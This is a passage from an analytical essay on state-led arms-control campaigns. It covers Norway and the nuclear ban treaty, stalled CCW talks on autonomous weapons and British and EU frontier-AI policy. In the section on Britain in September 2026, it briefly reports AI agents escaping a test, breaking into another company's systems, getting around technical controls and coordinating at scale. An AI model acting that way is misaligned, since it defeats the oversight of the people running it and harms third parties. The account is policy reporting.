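Norway's centre-left coalition lost the election of September 2013, and a government of the Conservative and Progress parties took office in October. Norway gave up its role as sponsor gradually. The new government was willing to keep discussing the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, but it would not work for a ban. That October, Norway was among 125 states that declared that it was in the interest of humanity's survival that nuclear weapons never be used again "under any circumstances". A list of grants in *Skriftlig spørsmål nr. 1369 (2015-2016)* (2016), a written question in Norway's parliament, shows that ICAN's agreement ran from 2013 to 2015. ILPI had an agreement until 2016.

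Mexico held its conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and the chairman concluded that the discussions should lead to a legally binding instrument. Austria held the third in Vienna that December, with 158 states present according to ICAN. At the close, the Austrian government made what became known as the Austrian Pledge. The European Leadership Network reported that Austria promised to pursue measures "to fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and to cooperate with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them. The gap was the lack of a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, as treaties already did for biological and chemical weapons.

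The pledge gave the campaign a demand that a government had publicly adopted. Because Austria spoke only for itself, it did not need anyone's agreement, and no delegation in Vienna could weaken the wording. Other governments could then add their names one at a time, and 135 eventually gave it formal support, according to the European Leadership Network's *Alexander Kmentt*.

The NPT's 2015 review conference failed to agree on a final document because of a dispute about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Austria, Mexico, Ireland and South Africa took nuclear disarmament to the General Assembly instead, which can decide by majority vote, and that autumn the Assembly set up a working group open to all states. Norway took part and tried to steer the group towards consensus, but the majority recommended negotiating a ban. In December 2016, 113 states voted for a resolution convening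 the negotiations, and on 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty in New York. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

Norway's departure therefore did not stop the campaign, and the timing partly explains why. Mexico had offered to host the second conference six months before the Norwegian election. Norway had also worked with both of its successors earlier, and by recruiting a core group it had prepared them to take over, whether or not it meant to. VCDNP's *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of a talk by Kmentt at a Vienna research centre, describes Norway as one of the campaign's early leaders and a partner of Austria and Mexico at the United Nations.

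The General Assembly also made a sponsor's money less important, because the United Nations supplied the negotiators with a building, interpreters and voting rules. ICAN still needed money, and Development Today writes that the loss of its Norwegian grant in 2015 brought the organisation "to its knees". By then Austria had made its pledge and most of the world's governments had endorsed a humanitarian statement. In 2011 the campaign had few partners and hardly any other income, and it might not have recovered if Norway had left then.

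No single state was indispensable, then, but some state had to take over because ICAN could not convene negotiations itself. Austria clearly met four parts of the test for a champion: it demanded a specific rule, helped to get talks convened with a closing date, worked with a core group and proceeded without the great powers. It is less clear whether Austria met the remaining part, making a sacrifice, because it is neutral and has no nuclear ally to offend, so it gave up much less than Norway would have.

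### Three explanations for Norway's retreat

| Date | Government | What Norway did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Labour-led (Stoltenberg) | Hosted the first humanitarian conference |
| Late 2015 | Conservative-led (Solberg) | Abstained on setting up the working group |
| Late 2016 | Conservative-led (Solberg) | Voted against negotiating a ban |
| 2017 | Conservative-led (Solberg) | Stayed away from the negotiations |
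| 2022 and 2023 | Labour-led (Støre) | Observed meetings of the treaty's members but ruled out joining |
| 2025 | Labour-led (Støre) | Sent no observer |
| November 2026 | Labour-led (Støre) | Was absent when the treaty's first review conference opened |

Party politics is an obvious possible explanation, since Norway changed course after an election. In March 2015 parliament debated a proposal from members of three smaller parties that Norway should work for a global ban. *Norway parliament debate on March 12, 2015*, an unofficial translation published by PNND, a network of legislators, shows that the two governing parties opposed it. A Progress Party member called it a sign of "boundless naivety". Anniken Huitfeldt of Labour wanted Norway to take a leading role but also said that NATO membership gave it a different part to play from Austria's.

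Campaigners also thought the cuts to their funding were political. The government said it had stopped supporting anti-nuclear groups because the money did not qualify as development aid. Development Today's *Aid cuts targeted process leading to UN ban on nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that the groups did not believe this. The official reason may have been true, but a government that wanted the campaign to continue could have paid from another budget.

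Foreign Minister Børge Brende gave a different reason for refusing to support a ban. He cited NATO's 2010 strategy, which commits it to remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the strategy was already in force when Norway hosted the Oslo conference. NATO adopts such documents unanimously, so the Labour-led government had agreed to it.

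Two other things had changed since Oslo. The campaign had moved from presenting facts about explosions, which no alliance document forbids, to demanding a ban, and Russia had annexed Crimea in March 2014. Brende told members of parliament that, the day before their debate, Russia had asserted a right to station nuclear weapons there. Both changes came after the election, so we cannot observe how the old government would have responded to them. NewsInEnglish.no's *Norway blasted over UN nuclear vote* (2015) called it unlikely that Labour would have acted differently, and reported that the party would not back a motion telling the foreign minister how to vote.

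The third explanation is direct pressure from the United States. Before the 2016 vote, Washington sent NATO members a paper, quoted in ICAN's policy profile *Norway*, that "strongly encourage[d]" them to vote no, "not to merely abstain", and to stay out of any negotiations. Norway had abstained the year before and now voted no. Its government and foreign minister had not changed, so a change of party cannot explain this second step. The American request might explain it, although the 2016 resolution also went further than the previous year's by convening negotiations. The Netherlands received the same request and attended the talks because its parliament insisted, but its government still voted against the result.

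The sixteen governments that issued the first humanitarian statement in 2012 provide a rough check on whether alliance membership explains support for the treaty. Norway and Denmark, the only NATO members among them, stayed away from the 2017 vote. The other fourteen, including Chile, Egypt, Indonesia and the Holy See, all voted for the treaty. These governments had little in common in their party politics, but they split exactly along NATO membership.

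NATO membership mattered more here than it had for cluster munitions because the nuclear ban would have had more serious consequences for Norway. The cluster-munition treaty lets its members fight alongside states that still use the weapon. The nuclear treaty bars its members from helping or encouraging anyone to use or possess nuclear weapons, and from letting others station them on their territory. *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty* (2018), which the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs produced at parliament's request, found that ratification would conflict with Norway's political commitments but not with the North Atlantic Treaty itself, which does not mention nuclear weapons. Norway would have to leave the group in which allies discuss nuclear policy, and the ministry recalled that countries which added dissenting footnotes to NATO declarations after 1979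 had lost influence.

### The same people, back in office

Norway's later governments make it possible to partly separate the influence of individual leaders from that of NATO membership. Støre, who had launched the cluster-munition process, became prime minister in October 2021, leading a coalition that had promised to observe the first meeting of the treaty's members. No other NATO member had done so. When Norway attended the meeting in Vienna in June 2022, it said that its presence was "not a step towards signing nor ratifying" and that it stood fully behind NATO's nuclear posture. It also continued to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty.

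Eide, who had chaired the Oslo conference, was foreign minister again when Norway stopped attending. Teige (2026) reports in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* that Eide sent no observers in 2025 because of heightened threats and the need for unity in NATO. On 25 November 2026, Eide told parliament that joining the treaty would conflict with Norway's commitments to the alliance, and pointed to Russia's nuclear threats and its war against Ukraine. Brende had made much the same argument eleven years earlier.

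Committed individuals explain much of how the campaign began but very little of Norway's policy once a ban was on offer. NATO membership doesn't decide everything either, since Norway was also a member in 2013. Membership seems to leave a government some room to choose its own policy, but less as the demand becomes more specific and the threat more serious. Støre's government used the room it still had in 2022 and 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, and then gave it up.

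Voters do not seem to have forced Norway's retreat. In a 2019 poll, 78 per cent of Norwegians wanted their government to join the treaty, and most of those would have accepted Norway being the first NATO country to do so. The harm to civilians also cannot explain why Norway led the ban on cluster bombs but refused the ban on nuclear weapons, because a nuclear explosion does everything to civilians that a cluster bomb does, on a far larger scale.

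### A treaty without the nuclear-armed states

By December 2026, 101 countries had joined the treaty or started the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, nor were the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties also lack the largest military powers, but many of their members had weapons of their own to destroy. A sponsor can evidently win a treaty that binds none of the states holding the weapon, and an AI treaty without the United States and China raises the same worry.

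Supporters knew this when they began. Kmentt (2021), in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, calls a ban the only potentially transformational step that states without nuclear weapons could take by themselves. When nuclear-armed states complain that the treaty will not eliminate a single weapon, he finds the argument circular, because it holds only as long as they refuse to join. He is right, but the same complaint is not circular when it comes from a critic without nuclear weapons.

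Kmentt argues that stigma can influence states outside the treaty. A ban declares the weapon unlawful and morally unacceptable. People in democracies that rely on nuclear deterrence then have a reason to ask whether its benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe, and their governments find it harder to present the weapons as normal. If a nuclear-armed state later decides to disarm, the legal framework is already in place. He cites the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as cases where prohibition laid the basis for elimination.

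The chemical weapons convention is a weak precedent for a ban that the nuclear-armed states reject, because the United States and Russia, which held the largest chemical stockpiles, helped to negotiate it and joined it. Landmines are a better precedent, since some states outside the mine ban treaty stopped exporting them, although no great power had built its defence on mines.

Norway is a fair test of the argument. If stigma can change policy anywhere in NATO, it should do so in a country where most people want to join the treaty, many cities have called for it, and six former prime ministers, foreign ministers and defence ministers have signed an open letter in favour. This pressure helped bring Norway to Vienna as an observer, but it has not changed the country's reliance on nuclear deterrence. The American paper of 2016 supports the argument, because Washington would hardly have lobbied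 its allies against a treaty it thought harmless. The paper is evidence that the United States feared an effect on its alliances, but not that the effect has occurred. The treaty has been in force only since January 2021, and stigma may need more time to change policy.

The absence of the nuclear-armed states also limits what members can do for victims. The treaty makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the members it harmed, but no such state has joined. At the first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, governments discussed a trust fund that would depend on voluntary contributions. They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off setting up the fund, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports.

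## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks under a consensus rule

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Some have existed for decades, such as warship guns that fire at incoming missiles by themselves and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in the CCW since 2014. By the autumn of 2026 most governments wanted a treaty, as most had wanted a nuclear ban ten years earlier, but none had opened negotiations that the military powers could not block.

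### From a London launch to a draft in Geneva

A few academics had been warning about "killer robots" since 2004, but the large campaigning organisations ignored them. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in a 2012 report. Within a month, nine well-known groups had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, as Carpenter recounts in World Politics Review. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013.

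The CCW took up autonomous weapons unusually fast. Its members held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. For years the group's task was to discuss the weapons and report back, and the 2021 review conference agreed to little more than further talks.

In 2023 the members asked the experts to write down, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it from one session to the next. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring team. That same month the experts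 agreed on a set of elements, after American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

### Five days in November 2026

The review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had two proposals before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

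The United States had suggested a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia also resisted binding rules. Both governments had earlier said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and diplomats did much of the remaining work behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the wording changed. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the successive drafts are specific enough for readers to follow the changes.

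| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
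| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The governments that wanted a treaty made most of these changes as concessions to Russia and the United States. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked in a video message that week for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates removed nearly the same words in the last hours.

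The decision of 21 November gives the experts two years to draw up rules and leaves open whether the rules will be binding. It also gives an unwilling government two chances to block the rules, because the experts must agree on the text by consensus and a later CCW meeting would also need consensus to adopt it as a binding protocol.

About 100 countries had supported binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The campaign counted 98 halfway through the week. The CCW has 128 members, so even if a few of the supporters were only observers, a binding mandate would easily have won a majority vote and probably a two-thirds vote too. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions would have lost both votes in 2006, so the consensus rule explains the 2026 outcome better than the 2006 one.

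The count may slightly overstate support for the cause, because a government that expects Russia to block a proposal can back it without working out what it would give up.

### Austria and its partners

Austria has done more than any other government to keep the issue on the international agenda. In 2020 it was the only EU member among the 30 states that supported a ban. In April 2024 it held a conference in Vienna that drew delegates from more than 140 states. The chief organiser was Alexander Kmentt, who had run Austria's part in the campaign for the nuclear ban. Other governments had already held regional meetings. Costa Rica hosted one for Latin America and the Caribbean in February 2023, and Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone hosted later ones. The Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty.

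Austria also took the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The votes below are from the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
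| 2025 | Completion of the elements in Geneva | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | Negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The number of states in favour hardly changed as the request grew from a report to negotiations, which suggests that most of these governments meant what they had voted for. In total, 163 states voted for the 2026 resolution, but only about 100 spoke for binding rules in Geneva three weeks later. One reason is that supporting "an instrument" commits a government to less than supporting a binding one. Another is that the CCW has fewer members than the United Nations.

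The United States joined the opponents in 2025, after a change of president. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted with it in 2026. China did not vote with them.

None of these resolutions opened negotiations, although the Assembly had opened them before on the arms trade and nuclear weapons. The 2024 resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The 2026 resolution sent the question back to the CCW. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, also looked to the CCW in September 2026, at a meeting in New York that Austria sponsored with Nigeria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Meinl-Reisinger as saying that it was time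 to act and that the CCW "must now decide to begin negotiations".

By the five-part test, Austria is so far a sponsor but not a champion. It has recruited a capable core group and proposed a closing date. But the October 2026 proposal named no weapon or practice that states would have to give up, and it depended on the CCW to convene the talks. Austria went ahead without the great powers on nuclear weapons, but it has not said it will do so here. It has also acted later in the campaign than Canada and Norway did. Canada set its deadline four years after the landmine campaign began, and Norway announced its conference three years after campaigners founded the Cluster Munition Coalition. Austria's Vienna conference came eleven years after the London launch and set no date for a treaty.

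### Why nobody has left Geneva

Inexperience cannot be the reason, because four of the seven governments behind the October proposal had already helped to run a negotiation outside the CCW. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand all belonged to the core group on cluster munitions.

Shortly after the 2021 conference, Carpenter explained in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* (World Politics Review) why campaigners had stayed in the CCW talks. Campaigners use the meetings to find sympathetic diplomats, learn the opposing arguments and assemble a coalition, all of which they can do even if the meetings fail. On this view, ten years of failure were useful preparation. Carpenter thought the only thing missing was a state with enough commitment and money to host a separate process, and named New Zealand, Austria and Germany as candidates. Carpenter ended by predicting that governments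 would meet again within five years, outside Geneva.

They did meet in Vienna and New York, but the experts and the review conference both went back to Geneva. The prediction failed because no host came forward, which was the one condition Carpenter had identified. The landmine and cluster-munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed review conference, while autonomous weapons have now been through three.

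One likely reason supporters have not left the CCW is that its talks on this subject have never clearly failed. The 2023 mandate gave them a draft to work on and a 2026 conference where they could use it. Leaving before then would have meant abandoning a text they had spent years improving. The latest decision could discourage them from leaving until 2028. Its two-year timetable gives governments that want to wait an argument for doing so, and any that want to leave have to persuade their partners that the timetable is worthless before anyone has seen a draft.

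The likely hosts may also have become more cautious. Canada and Norway took large risks for earlier treaties but did little on autonomous weapons in the campaign's first years. In October 2026 Norway asked the CCW for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Five European states had left the landmine treaty within the previous year because they feared Russia, and drones had become central to the war in Ukraine. A NATO government that hosted a conference to restrict autonomous weapons would have to defend the timing to its own army. Of the seven governments behind the October proposal, only Belgium belongs to NATO. This explanation is inferred from which governments have come forward, and no government has given it as its reason.

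Campaigners responded to the decision of 21 November by asking states to leave the talks. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of AI, said that governments had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urged frustrated governments to take the subject to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Reuters reported that some former military officials also thought states should be ready to consider a process outside the present framework.

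Governments were more restrained. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, but it did not threaten to pursue a treaty elsewhere. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". By early December no government had announced a separate negotiation.

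The case for staying in the consensus forum is that key states would be absent from talks elsewhere. Two days after the conference, Guterres repeated his support for a ban and said that the capacity to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries and a few companies (allAfrica, 2026). That concentration weakens the case for a treaty that those two countries would not join. Christopher Musa, Nigeria's defence minister, wants rules that preserve human control while assuring states that restraint will not harm their legitimate security. Negotiators would struggle to give that assurance to governments outside the talks.

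The United States and Russia have mostly used their participation in the CCW talks to remove rules rather than write them, which weakens the argument for staying. A protocol adopted in Geneva would also bind only the states that ratified it, so even if the talks fully succeeded, the two governments might still stay out. The CCW's advantage is the chance that they would accept a weak text, and the value of that chance depends on how weak the text would have to be.

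### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

In a 2021 article, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer concluded that the campaign was copying the approach of earlier successful campaigns, which did not suit its subject. They compared it with the campaigns on blinding lasers and landmines, and used cluster munitions only for supporting examples. They chose lasers and landmines because diplomats constantly cite both and because states banned blinding lasers inside the CCW and landmines outside it. For each weapon, they examined how campaigners described the issue, how they tried to influence governments and the public, and which institution they used.

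They found few important differences in the second of these. The campaign against autonomous weapons had about 160 member organisations in 66 countries by May 2020, and many of its people had worked on the earlier treaties. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the Secretary-General supported it. Governments almost unanimously credited it with putting the subject on the agenda.

Unlike a landmine, which a delegate can recognise, autonomy is a function that an army can add to nearly any weapon and switch on for only part of a mission. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Unlike landmines and lasers, autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, and they do not clearly break the existing laws of war. Campaigners said that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, but better software could weaken that objection, and even opponents of the weapons accepted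 that some uses might be lawful. The name "killer robots" made the subject vivid but also made it sound like science fiction, which let the campaign's opponents call the talks premature.

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue mainly that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, which stays true however accurate the machine becomes. They should ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category that nobody can define. They should also try to change how the CCW makes decisions before giving up on it, because consensus is a custom that the convention does not require.

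The first of these would mean giving up much of what makes campaigns succeed, according to the attribute theory. An insult to dignity is not a bodily injury, and people in different cultures may disagree about it more than about a severed leg. The article predicted that the public would react more strongly to the dignity argument. Guterres now uses that argument, and the language of human control has spread widely among governments, so this part of the article's advice has been tested to some extent. Support for a treaty grew greatly over the same period, though the campaign had begun to move in this direction before the article appeared.

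Their advice on voting has had no comparable test. A chair who called a vote in the CCW would break with decades of practice, and Russia disrupted the 2026 conference over much smaller procedural questions. A majority vote would also probably leave the military powers outside the resulting protocol, which would remove the main advantage of negotiating in Geneva.

They opposed an early exit because they thought a ban lacked both a champion and a large enough group of supporters, including influential ones. They used the rule of thumb that new norms spread quickly once about a third of all states (roughly 65) support them, and only 30 states supported a ban when they wrote. By October 2026, 130 countries had signalled support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The two figures measure different things, since many of the 130 would ban some of the weapons and regulate others, but the shortage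 of supporters has plainly eased, although there is still no champion.

The study's design limits what it can show about causes. Both of its completed cases were successes, a weakness Price found in much of the earlier work, and the authors state that they cannot rank the factors or say which combination would be enough. Sauer was also close to the campaign. According to his author's note in *Stepping back from the brink*, he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped to found the campaign.

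### The weapon or the forum

The attribute theory explains the first ten years reasonably well. Campaigners had no photographs of victims and could not say exactly what they wanted to ban, and the armed forces expected much from the technology. Blinding lasers also had hardly any victims when states banned them, but armies had little use for the weapons.

Some of these attributes have since changed. In August 2026 the *New York Times* reported civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons. The link is still hard to prove, because the wound and often the wreckage look the same whether or not a person chose the target. As with depleted uranium, the army that fired the weapon holds the best evidence, here its software and records. Victims may therefore become numerous but remain hard to identify, and the causal chain may remain disputed.

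The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons explains less than it once did. Despite it, the experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, and about 100 governments said they were ready for binding rules. But those governments have not had to settle the hardest questions among themselves. The elements were weak, and the seven governments' proposal left every prohibition for later.

Of the issue's attributes, military value best fits the conduct of the United States and Russia. It explains why they object, while the consensus rule explains why their objections block an agreement for everyone else. Where states can vote or meet separately, those that value a weapon can stay out of a treaty but cannot prevent it, as happened with landmines. But military value does not determine a government's position. The United States was already interested in autonomous weapons before it changed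 its vote in 2025, though the resolutions had also become more demanding.

For now, the evidence favours the forum and the lack of a champion as the reasons no negotiation has begun, because there are enough supporters to start one. It is much less informative about whether they could finish one. The attributes could still defeat a treaty during negotiations if the supporters found that they disagreed about which weapons to give up.

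A separate negotiation among willing governments would be the best test. If they agreed on a definition and a list of prohibitions within a year or two, the veto would look like the cause of the delay in Geneva. If they split over which drones to exempt, or exempted everything their own armies wanted, the nature of the weapon would be the greater obstacle. The host would have to invite governments that have autonomous weapons or plan to buy them, because an agreement among states that want none would be very weak evidence.

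A well-documented attack could test whether the lack of documented victims or the veto has been the bigger obstacle to binding rules, without any change of forum. Suppose investigators proved, from recovered software or an army's own records, that a weapon had chosen and killed a group of civilians by itself. If Russia and the United States then accepted binding rules under the same procedure, the lack of victims would have been the bigger obstacle. The veto would have mattered more if dozens of other governments hardened their positions but the text did not change.

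Evidence of officials' reasons is harder to obtain but might settle the question sooner. Interviews and ministry papers from Austria, Mexico and Brazil, like those scholars have used for Norway, would show whether these governments have held back because they doubt that anyone can define the weapon, because they expect poor attendance, or because an ally has asked them to wait.

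## Frontier AI from 2023 to mid-September 2026: a British summit, a European law and citizens' campaigns

About 100 governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but none has offered to host separate negotiations. By contrast, Britain hosted an international summit on the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023, about two years before the largest campaigns for a ban began. That makes Britain the most obvious early candidate for state champion. The other candidate is the European Union, whose AI Act puts special duties on companies that develop the most capable models.

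### Bletchley Park

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited governments, researchers and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration there warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The governments agreed to study the risks together and to hold more summits, but they agreed to no prohibitions. Sunak had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate.

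Unlike Axworthy in Ottawa, nobody at Bletchley followed the declaration by setting a date for a treaty. A similar challenge from Sunak might have driven away the United States or China, whose joint presence was the summit's main achievement. Some members of his party had objected even to inviting China.

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was the closest the summits came to a limit on frontier AI, but each company chose its own thresholds, and no government undertook to enforce them.

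### A testing institute instead of a rule

At the summit, Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister calls it the first body of its kind in the world (Narayan, 2026). By January 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, a minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Companies take part voluntarily. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story published by AJ Bell.

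Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Eighteen months later it had published neither a consultation nor a draft law, as the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained in the same debate.

At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The statement contained no limits on AI, so the refusal is weak evidence that Britain had turned against them, and Britain did sign a text in Paris in November 2026. But the refusal aligned Britain with the United States against many of the governments it had brought together at Bletchley.

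Three days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or free speech. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute now talked about different dangers, but its powers did not change. As before, it could measure a model's capabilities and advise the company, but it could not stop a release.

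### The British answer in September 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. That month OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In his statement of 7 September, Narayan described this and similar incidents at Anthropic and at the institute. Agents had got around technical controls and reached real systems, and in one case hundreds of them had coordinated over several days.

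Narayan told Parliament that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He announced, or reminded Parliament of, new security guidance, a bill on cyber defence and £115 million for work on biosecurity and incident response. He did not propose a treaty or any limit on what companies may develop.

Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions had made much the same argument, promising better fuses until the M-85 failed in Lebanon. Narayan's argument has not had a comparable test. He also conceded that AI could advance faster than the techniques for controlling it, which would be a "significant risk" to public safety, but he did not say what the government would do in that case.

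On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they asked him to support a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing". That phrase comes close to describing a champion with a core group. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

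The government's other answers that month were no more supportive. A peer asked the Foreign Office what it was discussing with other governments about international regulation of superintelligence. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions shared information about models and a British-chaired network for the science of testing, but no talks on a rule. Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", so he had not permanently ruled out a ban.

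Soon afterwards Narayan gave a stranger reason for opposing the bill. At the Labour conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer cited in the same article, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the training itself is not banned. The law also does little to restrict training abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training on Getty's pictures, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

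If Narayan were right, Britain would give up almost nothing by passing a domestic ban. Canada had found it easier to lead on landmines because its military sacrifice was small. The minister's argument is therefore a poor reason for refusing to champion a ban, though it may be a fair reason for not devoting parliamentary time to one.

From November 2023 to mid-September 2026, Britain did not fully meet any part of the five-part test of a champion. It did not call for a rule requiring anyone to stop doing something. It convened governments around a declaration, without a draft treaty or a deadline. It came closest to meeting the requirement for a core group, since it drew other governments into a series of summits and a network of testing bodies, but it recruited them for research. It spent money and put up with criticism over China, which were modest sacrifices, and in Paris it avoided a quarrel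 with Washington. It never had to decide whether to proceed without the great powers because it never began anything they opposed.

Britain knew how to do more because it had helped to lead the work on the Arms Trade Treaty. Since 2023, British ministers have said that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and that Britain leads the world on AI safety. A critic could hold them to those statements, as campaigners did over cluster munitions, but no negotiation on frontier AI had a closing date that would force ministers to choose. On 30 November 2026 Burnham did call for international agreement on four "guardrails", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

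### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission about such a model, evaluate it (partly by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

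These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

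Nearly all of this obliges companies to test, report and disclose, so it does not limit frontier AI in the sense used here. One partial exception is that the Act forbids certain uses of AI whatever the size of the model, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Another is that the Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Doing this to a frontier model would impose a real limit, but only on sales in Europe.

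A law for one's own market, unlike an international rule, requires nothing of other governments. The Act applies to companies that want European customers. It exempts military and national security uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a laboratory in California can train a dangerous model and use it internally, largely outside the Act's reach. No other state has promised to restrain its own companies in return. The EU can also change the Act by itself, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of it, the rules on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment.

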